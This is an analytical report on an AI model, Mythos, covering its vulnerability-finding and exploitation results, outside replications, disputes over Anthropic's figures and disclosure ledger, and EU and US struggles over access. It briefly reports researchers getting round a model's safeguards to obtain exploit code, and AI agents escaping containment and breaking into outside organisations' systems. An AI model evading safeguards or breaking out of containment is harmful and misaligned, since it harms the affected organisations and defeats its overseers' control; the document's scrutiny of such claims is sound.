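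Mozilla also had an early version of Mythos. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes a post in which Mozilla wrote that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Because Mozilla had to write and ship the fixes, its number is harder to dismiss than a list of suspected flaws.

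Mozilla's engineers also noticed that AI-written bug reports had improved. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Willison (2026) quoted them as saying that such reports had recently been known mostly as "unwanted slop", which takes little effort to produce but a lot to answer, and that now "the bugs are very good". According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. But the team could now find many more bugs in a short time.

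Anthropic cited the jump from 22 to 271 as evidence of the model's strength, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Mozilla's team had been working on the problem around the clock since February and may have put far more effort into the second search. Epoch AI found the same problem across Glasswing. Among 21 notable organisations, newly recorded high and critical vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. A better model could explain the increase, but so could a sudden rise in spending, since Glasswing came with free usage credits. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give an older model the same budget.

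The result from curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of products, was much less impressive. Mythos reported five findings. According to Garrity, the maintainers judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug, and one a low-severity vulnerability. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than the AI tools his project had used before. But his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes the security reports sent to curl improving from "AI slop" to "high quality chaos" by about March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

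Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in existence, and earlier tools had already removed many of its flaws. But AISLE, a start-up that sells AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws, later found six CVE-listed vulnerabilities that remained in the repaired code. This is evidence against the idea that Mythos finds every flaw, though it comes from a single project with unusually clean code.

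### What testers with access found

Around mid-March, Anthropic invited XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, to assess Mythos Preview. XBOW has not said which checkpoint it used. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a benchmark built from open-source web applications, each frozen at a version with a known flaw. To pass, the system had to demonstrate a working exploit of the flaw within 80 actions. Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55 per cent fewer when both could read the source code.

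The model did worse at judging its own work, and tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice. When XBOW asked whether particular scripts were safe to run on a customer's site, the model was right 77.8 per cent of the time, compared with 81.2 per cent for Opus 4.6. Ziegler also found that Mythos Preview was not the best model on XBOW's benchmarks once he accounted for its estimated running cost. A company could often do better by letting a cheaper model work for longer.

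In its May update, Anthropic quoted XBOW's praise, including the phrase "absolutely unprecedented precision", but left out XBOW's findings on judgement and cost. XBOW has its own interest here, since Ziegler concludes that the model needs a product like XBOW's around it. His criticisms still deserve some weight, because a company invited by Anthropic had little to gain from making them.

Two academic benchmarks offer better evidence on exploitation. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and scores points for each of 16 capabilities it gains, up to running arbitrary code. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. According to Anthropic, which supported the development of both benchmarks, Mythos Preview performed best on each.

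Outsiders can only partly inspect these results. Epoch AI recalculated other models' ExploitBench scores from published records of their runs. The records did not include the April version of Mythos Preview, so Epoch AI copied that model's scores from the benchmark's website. It still concluded that the model was a clear advance in exploitation, because several different tests supported that conclusion. It was much less sure about discovery, for which it knew of no public benchmark that was still hard enough. It thought the main gains in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgements of which flaws were serious. The second gain is in some tension with what XBOW found.

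Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested discovery more directly in August by running Mythos 5 through Anthropic's own scanning product. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used four codebases in which people had already confirmed 144 flaws of one type, where a program lets a user open someone else's data by changing a number in a request. Mythos found 20 of them, or 13.9 per cent, which placed it 15th of 17 configurations. Its reports of this type of flaw were right 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 was right equally often and found 23.5 per cent of the flaws.

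Those numbers measure the product as much as the model. Anthropic had set up its scanner to look for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep could not run Mythos without the scanner. This indirect access restricts testers as well as attackers. Semgrep also used a different method to score Mythos than to score the other models. The surrounding software can greatly affect results. In the same tests, one OpenAI model found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best setup as in its worst.

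### Rebuilding the results with public models

People without access to Mythos had to judge the claims from the flaws that Anthropic had described in detail, which the software's makers had already fixed. These were a tiny sample in April, when Carlini and colleagues wrote that more than 99 per cent of the flaws they had found were still unpatched and therefore secret.

Much of the dispute centred on two flaws. One, in the operating system FreeBSD, had existed for 17 years and let a stranger take full control of certain machines over a network. It is a simple mistake, in which the program copies data into a space without checking that the data fits. The other, in OpenBSD, had existed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It is much harder to spot because it depends on two mistakes that cause harm only when a very large number wraps around and the computer reads it as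 negative.

Three security companies published tests within a short time, with results that seem to contradict each other.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The faulty function, with background | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 |
| Vidoc | The faulty file, which the model divided into sections | Found by both models in every run | Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
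| Semgrep, narrow | The faulty function | All three leading commercial models found it in every run | No model explained it fully on a reliable basis |
| Semgrep, wide | The whole faulty file | GPT-5.4 came close in 2 of 8 runs | No model explained it fully |

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* presented AISLE's test as evidence that small, cheap models could recover much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased. One of the eight models that recognised the FreeBSD flaw cost 11 cents per million tokens. Fort acknowledged that AISLE had already isolated the relevant code, so the test left out the search through an entire operating system, which is most of the work.

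A reader soon gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models on both versions, three times each. All six found the flaw in the faulty code every time, but three also reported one in the repaired code every time, and only one was right about both versions in every run. The eight-out-of-eight result is therefore weak evidence, at least for the models that could not tell the two versions apart, since they may report a flaw whether or not there is one.

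In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep tried to remove the hints by giving five public models the whole file and asking them, eight times each, to find the vulnerability. None identified either flaw correctly and reliably. The models did much better when Semgrep supplied only the faulty function. Semgrep concluded that confirming a flaw someone else has found is far easier than discovering it.

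Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* is the most interesting of the three because it also started from the whole file, yet Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw every time. Semgrep's eight attempts with the same model all failed, probably because the procedure was different. Vidoc had the model divide the file into sections and had a separate agent study each one, so some agent was bound to look closely at the right lines. Vidoc's two models also found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, but only partly identified flaws in the video software FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, another cryptography library.

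Anthropic's procedure was also elaborate. Its instructions to Mythos Preview amounted to a request to find a security flaw, but it ran about a thousand searches on OpenBSD, assigned agents to different files, and let them run the software to test suspected flaws. The searches cost just under $20,000 in total. Semgrep's eight failures per model leave open whether a public model would succeed with the same effort. Vidoc knew which file to open and published no count of false alarms, so its success doesn't show what a full search would cost.

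Every company drew a conclusion that suited its business. Fort wrote that the advantage lies in the system around the model, which is what AISLE sells. Vidoc argued that companies need infrastructure to check and rank findings, which it offers. Semgrep found that models do best when conventional software, which Semgrep makes, first picks out the suspicious code. These conclusions deserve less weight than the companies' data, which are still useful because all three published prompts or detailed results that others can examine.

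The tests weakened the claim that only Mythos could find such flaws, because public models with a good procedure could find at least some of them. The tests barely addressed the claim about exploitation, since none of the three companies had its models build and run a working attack. AISLE asked its models to describe how they would attack, and several gave plausible answers, but AISLE did not test them. Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos depended heavily on the model's ability to build working attacks. Carlini and colleagues reported that engineers with no security training had asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. If that is right, the fact that public models can recognise flaws does not prove that the restriction was pointless.

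### How Anthropic reached "nearly 3,900"

For everything else, the public had to rely on Anthropic's own figures. The May update gave the results of scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it estimated that Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in them. The estimate works as follows:

1. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws.
2. It rated 6,202 of these as high or critical.
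3. Six outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the 6,202.
4. They confirmed 1,587 as real (90.6 per cent), and 1,094 as both real and high or critical (62.4 per cent).
5. Anthropic applied the 62.4 per cent to all 6,202, which gives about 3,870.

People had confirmed 1,094 severe flaws. The other 2,800 or so were an estimate of how many of the 4,450 unchecked findings were also severe. The estimate is sound only if the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. If they were severe half as often as the checked ones, the total would be about 2,500.

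The checked findings may not have been typical. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they sent "the highest severity bugs" to human reviewers. If the firms continued to check the most severe-looking findings first, the remainder would contain fewer severe flaws. Anthropic did not explain in its May update how it chose the 1,752 findings.

An earlier estimate also proved optimistic. In April, human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. Carlini and colleagues said that if this rate held, they would have over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. By May, the firms had rejected or downgraded more than a third of the severe findings they had checked. The model's ratings clearly looked less reliable in this larger sample, although the two percentages measure slightly different things.

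The share of findings confirmed as real flaws has held up better. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2 per cent of them, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. That total includes less severe findings and findings from other Claude models, so it does not test the May figure directly. Still, the rate stayed high across more than three times as many findings, which suggests that Anthropic did not get the May figure merely by choosing easy cases.

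This partly supplies the false-alarm rate whose absence Schneier and Lie had criticised in April. But Anthropic defines a real flaw generously, including flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could hardly ever reach the code. Anthropic describes the rate as only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear. Anthropic also hired the firms for this work. And a false-alarm rate doesn't show how many flaws the model missed, which Semgrep's August test tried to measure.

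### What a hash commitment proves

Anthropic published hash commitments to show that it knew of the flaws it was keeping secret. A hash function is a public formula that turns any document into a short code. The same document always produces the same code, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a detailed document from its code, or to write a second document with the same code.

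Suppose a researcher discovers on 7 April that a door lock's app accepts an empty password. The same day, she writes a two-page report, runs it through the hash function and posts the resulting code, which begins 4e91c7. Burglars can't learn about the flaw from the code. In July, the manufacturer fixes the app and she publishes the report. Anyone can now run the report through the same function, and if the whole code matches, she must have had exactly this report on 7 April.

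The code would still match if she was mistaken and the app rejects empty passwords after all. It would also match if the flaw was real but trivial, or if she had posted codes for her three best reports and thrown away a hundred bad ones. A commitment proves that a document existed by a certain date, but not that the flaw in it is real, severe or typical of what the model finds. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote, writing that the files behind their commitments "could be empty".

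Anthropic's public ledger applies the method to each finding that it has reported or plans to report. The hidden document contains a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, and the available severity ratings from Claude and the security firm. Once Anthropic reveals the document, outsiders can check that the company has not changed those ratings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also commits the company to never removing a code from the ledger. Outsiders can therefore count the entries that Anthropic withdraws, which partly addresses the worry about discarded failures. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing its document, they see only the code and a date and never learn what went wrong.

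The dates also need care, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the code. The method can only prove that a document existed when somebody outside the company first saw its code, so an outsider who wanted to rely on the dates would have to keep copies of the ledger.

Outsiders also can't judge the findings that are still hidden. They would need privileged access, like the access METR has had to some of Anthropic's evidence about other risks.

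### Auditing the ledger

The most persistent outside reader of the ledger has been Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. When he examined it in June for *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he found only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. Ten findings were still undisclosed after Anthropic's own 90-day limit. The ledger also left out the FreeBSD flaw, Anthropic's best-known example. The day before, Schneier had written that there was "something fishy about the data".

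When Garrity returned to the ledger in September, Anthropic reported 26,153 findings in total. Only 2,736 of them had entries in the ledger, and they divided as follows:

- 2,096 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but had not marked as fixed
- 245 withdrawn
- 202 fixed
- 191 not yet reported
- 2 duplicates

More findings had been withdrawn than fixed, and Garrity thought this cast doubt on Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4 per cent of reviewed findings were real. That inference is weak, because a withdrawal need not mean a false alarm. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the details produces a new code. The low number of fixes also partly reflects how busy maintainers are, and in May some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Maintainers have fixed 0.8 per cent of all findings, but most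 of those findings had never reached a maintainer.

Garrity's other criticisms are harder to answer. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 findings as patched by maintainers, while the ledger listed 202 as fixed. The lists of public advisories also did not match the main ledger. Garrity suspected Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough. He also found 18 revealed flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests other people were finding some of the same flaws.

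Anthropic has since updated the ledger several times and explained some of the discrepancies. It lists a public identifier only after the disclosure period has ended and the responsible body has published the record, so the ledger will always list fewer identifiers than have been issued. In the November update, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of one another. The FreeBSD flaw is now listed.

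| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Public advisories issued | 462 | 733 |

By November Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them without a check by an outside firm. In April, Carlini and colleagues had described a process in which contractors examined every report by hand before Anthropic sent it. Some maintainers had asked for the unchecked reports. With this change, maintainers learn about flaws sooner, but volunteers have to sort out more false alarms.

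The severity ratings remain the weakest part of the record. Garrity looked at findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, and found that Claude had called 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers had called 51.3 per cent high or critical. Anthropic says this is because maintainers often apply rules specific to their project that Claude can't see. Maintainers may also prefer to play down flaws in their own software. Garrity asked Anthropic to publish the individual scores behind each rating, which would help outsiders see where the two sides differ.

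Anthropic publishes a more favourable comparison between Claude's severity ratings and those of the security firms. In November it covered 1,868 findings, and the firms gave the same rating as Claude to 88 per cent of them. Of the 1,430 that Claude had rated high or critical, the firms put 96 per cent in one of those two categories. That share was only 62.4 per cent in May. The main reason for the difference is probably that the November comparison covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to severe flaws when it decides what to report. Many findings that the firms rejected or downgraded would therefore have been left out. Even in this group, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings.

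## The European Union's five-month wait for access

Governments also needed Anthropic's permission to test Mythos Preview. Britain's AISI had permission before the launch on 7 April 2026, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not. The European Commission did not confirm that ENISA was testing a Mythos model until 10 September, 156 days after the launch. For the last 39 of those days, the Commission had legal power to demand access to some AI models, but it is uncertain whether that power covered a withheld model like Mythos.

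### From a declined invitation to a test

In early May, the European Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing. The company declined, citing short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Declining such an invitation has no legal consequence. The same month, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, to request access for ENISA.

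The hearing went ahead on 6 May without Anthropic. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Lucilla Sioli, who directs the EU AI Office, told the committee that her office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained the model. She also said the office's analysis showed "significant capabilities". Without access, the office could base that analysis only on what Anthropic and others had said about the model.

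Within days, George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. He said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look more cooperative than its rival, but its letter shows that a developer could offer access in May, before any law required it.

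Anthropic's own offer followed a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU agency to join Project Glasswing. ENISA had only an invitation, but some accounts in June treated it as if it already had the model. These included the Financial Times report mentioned earlier and *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU first had to set up an arrangement with suitable security safeguards. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quoted a source close to the talks who said the two sides still had to agree on terms.

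Then the US government suspended access to Anthropic's newest models. On 1 July the Commission said that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and that it would intensify the discussions, MLex reported in *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA received Mythos 5, the successor to the model that had prompted the dispute, ten weeks later. By then Anthropic also had version 5.1, but Techzine reported that ENISA did not receive it. The Next Web noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which safeguards were active in ENISA's version.

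ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the same time, having received it within about a week of its release on 3 September. The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because it had just released Astra, whereas Mythos 5 had never been generally available.

Britain's AISI had no legal power to demand Mythos Preview but tested it before launch by agreement. It also had simulated networks ready for the tests, whereas the EU had yet to work out how ENISA could hold the model securely. This difference in preparation may explain some of the delay after 1 June, but not the eight weeks before the offer.

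### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

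The Commission enforces these duties through the AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance | It must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code | The documents were insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
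| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An order to reduce a risk needs a serious concern based on an evaluation |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

If a developer states in its file that its model cannot carry out a network attack without human help, the AI Office can ask for the records of the tests behind that statement. If the records don't settle the matter, it can demand access to the model and have its own experts try the attack. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access, as well as for breaking the underlying rules. An order under Article 93 normally comes after a formal dialogue,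 in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding.

The Commission is in a much stronger position than a Glasswing partner, who accepts the developer's terms, because it decides what it wants to examine and by when. Independent scientists can also start the process through the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts created by the Act. A majority of the panel's members can send the Commission an alert about a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that such an alert allows the AI Office to request information, run an evaluation or ask for corrective measures.

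The AI Office needs staff to use its powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety, and The Next Web put the team that began enforcement at 36. The law helps by letting the office hire outside experts for an evaluation, but its own staff still have to decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer.

ENISA has none of these powers. Article 92 gives the Commission the right to demand access to a model. The Next Web reported that Article 55 lets regulators examine models, but that article lists the developer's duties.

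### When a withheld model counts as "on the market"

The Commission's powers depend on whether the developer, wherever it is based, has placed the model on the EU market. Article 3 defines "placing on the market" as making a model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The definition does not require an offer to the general public.

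According to Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own product and sells that product. (Recitals are the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. They guide courts in reading the articles but cannot create duties of their own.) The duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. However, the next sentence states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they could do.

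The Act probably covers a model lent to partners with European operations. If, for example, an American bank in Project Glasswing lets its security team in Frankfurt run Mythos 5, Anthropic is supplying the model for use in the EU as part of its business, even if it gives the bank free usage credits. Anthropic could argue that it supplied only the bank's American parent company, or that the programme was still a form of testing. Whether the first argument works depends on a contract that outsiders can't read. The second is weak once partners are paying for the model and using it to repair real software.

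Another argument could lead to the same result for Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5. The Act regulates models, and under recital 97 a model counts as on the market when it is inside the developer's own product. If Fable 5 was on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that Anthropic had also placed the model behind Mythos 5 on the market. Anthropic might answer that different safeguards make them two models. On 11 September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

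**A model offered only in the United States** is outside the Commission's power to demand access under Article 92. The Act covers some foreign companies if people in the EU use what their AI produces. This could include an American consultancy that sends a German client security reports written by its AI. But that provision applies to AI systems, meaning finished applications, and doesn't let the Commission demand the general-purpose model underneath. A developer can therefore avoid Article 92 by keeping European customers out. Those customers lose the model's help in defending themselves, and the Commission's harshest measure, a recall, would not affect a company that never entered the EU market.

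The hardest case is a model never offered to anyone. The internal-use exemption fits well if the model only proves theorems for the company's researchers, but not if it screens requests from paying European customers, because the company arguably could not provide its service without it. Many important uses fall between these two, such as writing code for a product or training the model's successor. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before placing them on the market.

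The law's binding articles require placement on the market, and a recital can't remove that requirement. The word "always" in recital 97 can be read as overriding it for the most dangerous models, and the law's purpose gives that reading some support, since a model can do harm without being on sale. But the sentence may mean only that a developer can't use the internal-use exemption for a systemic-risk model that it has also put on sale. On this more natural reading, the Commission has the least power over the most tightly held models, about which the public also knows the least.

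### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its powers within about a month, though not on Mythos. It asked more than 30 companies for information. Cornelißen dates the requests to late August, while *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Most requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the office. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

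Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating the two companies over AI agents that had broken into outside organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found them insufficient. In a speech in Dublin that day, Virkkunen said the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but she did not name the companies.

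The European Commission itself named OpenAI and Anthropic the following month. According to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office had asked both companies about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security practices. The Scientific Panel had contributed some of the questions.

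The office read the voluntary documents, judged them inadequate and asked for more. A misleading reply could lead to a fine. The exchange meets all three parts of Bovens's definition of accountability. The public has learned the subjects of the questions but not the answers.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarizes both sides as Euronews reported them. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the office would not police testing as such, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model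 escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform whose systems an OpenAI agent had entered. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The text of Article 2(8) supports Scannell, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it does not fit an accidental escape well. The official's argument about effects on the EU market resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, but that definition is for identifying which risks matter, not for deciding which models the law covers.

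The Commission has a better argument in Article 55. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Once a model is on the EU market, the Commission could therefore treat poor containment during its development as a failure to assess risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter described a similar theory to Bloomberg.

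The answer may also differ between models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) lists three models in Anthropic's incidents: Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. If Anthropic had already placed one of them on the EU market when it escaped, the exclusion for pre-market testing would not apply to it. The unreleased model would be the hardest case for the Commission and would set the most important precedent for withheld models.

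On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal case or found that either company had broken the law.

### Did the law open the door?

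The dates suggest that the EU gained access through negotiation rather than by using its legal powers. Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission's powers took effect. The offer went to ENISA, which has no power to demand a model and was to join Anthropic's own programme as a member. When access came, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier credited "constructive collaboration with Anthropic" in a statement quoted by Techzine, and did not mention a request under Article 92.

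Still, both sides knew throughout the talks that the Commission's powers would begin on 2 August. Regnier had said in May that the Commission would then "ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", LaCasse reported. A company that expects a regulator to be able to demand access in August has a reason to offer it in June, while it can still negotiate the terms. The Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement, and outsiders cannot tell how much the threat of the law mattered compared with the letters, the bad publicity and OpenAI's rival offer.

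The EU seems to have gained access through negotiation, with the approaching law as one reason to negotiate. AISI's experience shows that legal power was not necessary, and it would not have been sufficient in June, when Washington was the obstacle. If the Commission had already been able to demand access to Mythos 5, Anthropic might have had to either disobey an American order or face a European fine. CEPS complained that the EU was "queuing" to examine a threat to its own infrastructure, and that the United States could block access overnight.

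The EU had no such trouble with Chinese models whose weights are public. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, that the Commission's Joint Research Centre had downloaded some of them and was running them on its own secure computers without asking the developers for special access. The Centre can decide what to test and for how long, and no developer can withdraw the models if it dislikes the results.

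### What the public gets from an unpublished test

The Commission's September statement confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but gave no findings. Europeans may benefit even if ENISA never publishes any, because the agency can use the model to look for flaws in software that European hospitals and power companies rely on, and warn those organizations privately.

ENISA's tests could also make the AI Office harder to mislead. If a developer told the office that its model could not complete a type of attack, and ENISA had seen the model do so, the office would have grounds for a follow-up question and possibly a fine. Agence Europe reported that ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. The tests would help only if the terms of access let ENISA share its findings with the office, and if ENISA had tested the version the developer described.

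An unpublished test, though, does very little to check Anthropic's public claims. AISI's published figures let Epoch AI and others compare models and work out that the first results were for an older checkpoint. If ENISA publishes nothing, readers cannot tell whether it confirmed Anthropic's claims, found them exaggerated, lacked the staff to run difficult tests, or found a serious problem that it is discussing with the company.

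ENISA could publish the model version, the kinds of test it ran and the overall scores without describing any unpatched flaws, as AISI's reports show. If it doesn't, Europeans can still ask questions through their elected representatives, because EU law requires ENISA's executive director to report to the European Parliament when invited. The members whose invitation Anthropic declined in May could ask him what the tests found, although he might have to answer in private.

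## The US government decides who may use new models

The order that kept Mythos 5 from ENISA was one of several steps in June 2026 that gave the Trump administration a say in who could use new AI models. On 2 June the president set up a voluntary review of models before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline. On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations to use one of them again, and the same day OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved.

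Officials already had some informal influence over Anthropic's partner list before June. The public learned through leaks that the White House had objected in April to about 70 new Glasswing members, and The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites one unnamed official by way of Bloomberg. No published rule gave the White House a say in membership, but Anthropic told Axios that it was discussing new members with officials. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had also worked closely with officials since about late April on the approach behind the June order, so it helped shape the rules for its own supervision.

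### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the executive order in private, after the White House postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May over worries about American competitiveness. The final version allows a review of up to 30 days, down from 90 in the draft, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The full text is public as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Officials had 60 days to design a framework with three parts:

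1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of cyber abilities.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it "to other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

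The order's text places the 30 days before the limited release, not before public release as press reports usually said. The government therefore gets the model first, selected partners second and everyone else later, if at all. The third part gives officials a formal role in the kind of choice Anthropic had made for Glasswing. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools. Schneier and Lie had feared that a private company's list would miss organisations like these.

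Taking part is voluntary. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But that limit applies only to the section itself. Another clause preserves the departments' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, had found a way around the model's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) relays the administration's account that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic did not respond seriously. *Anthropic’s AI models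 are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

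Accounts of Lutnick's reasons differ. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both accounts can be right if Lutnick named a category of risk that the law recognises but gave no facts showing that the models fell into it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later.

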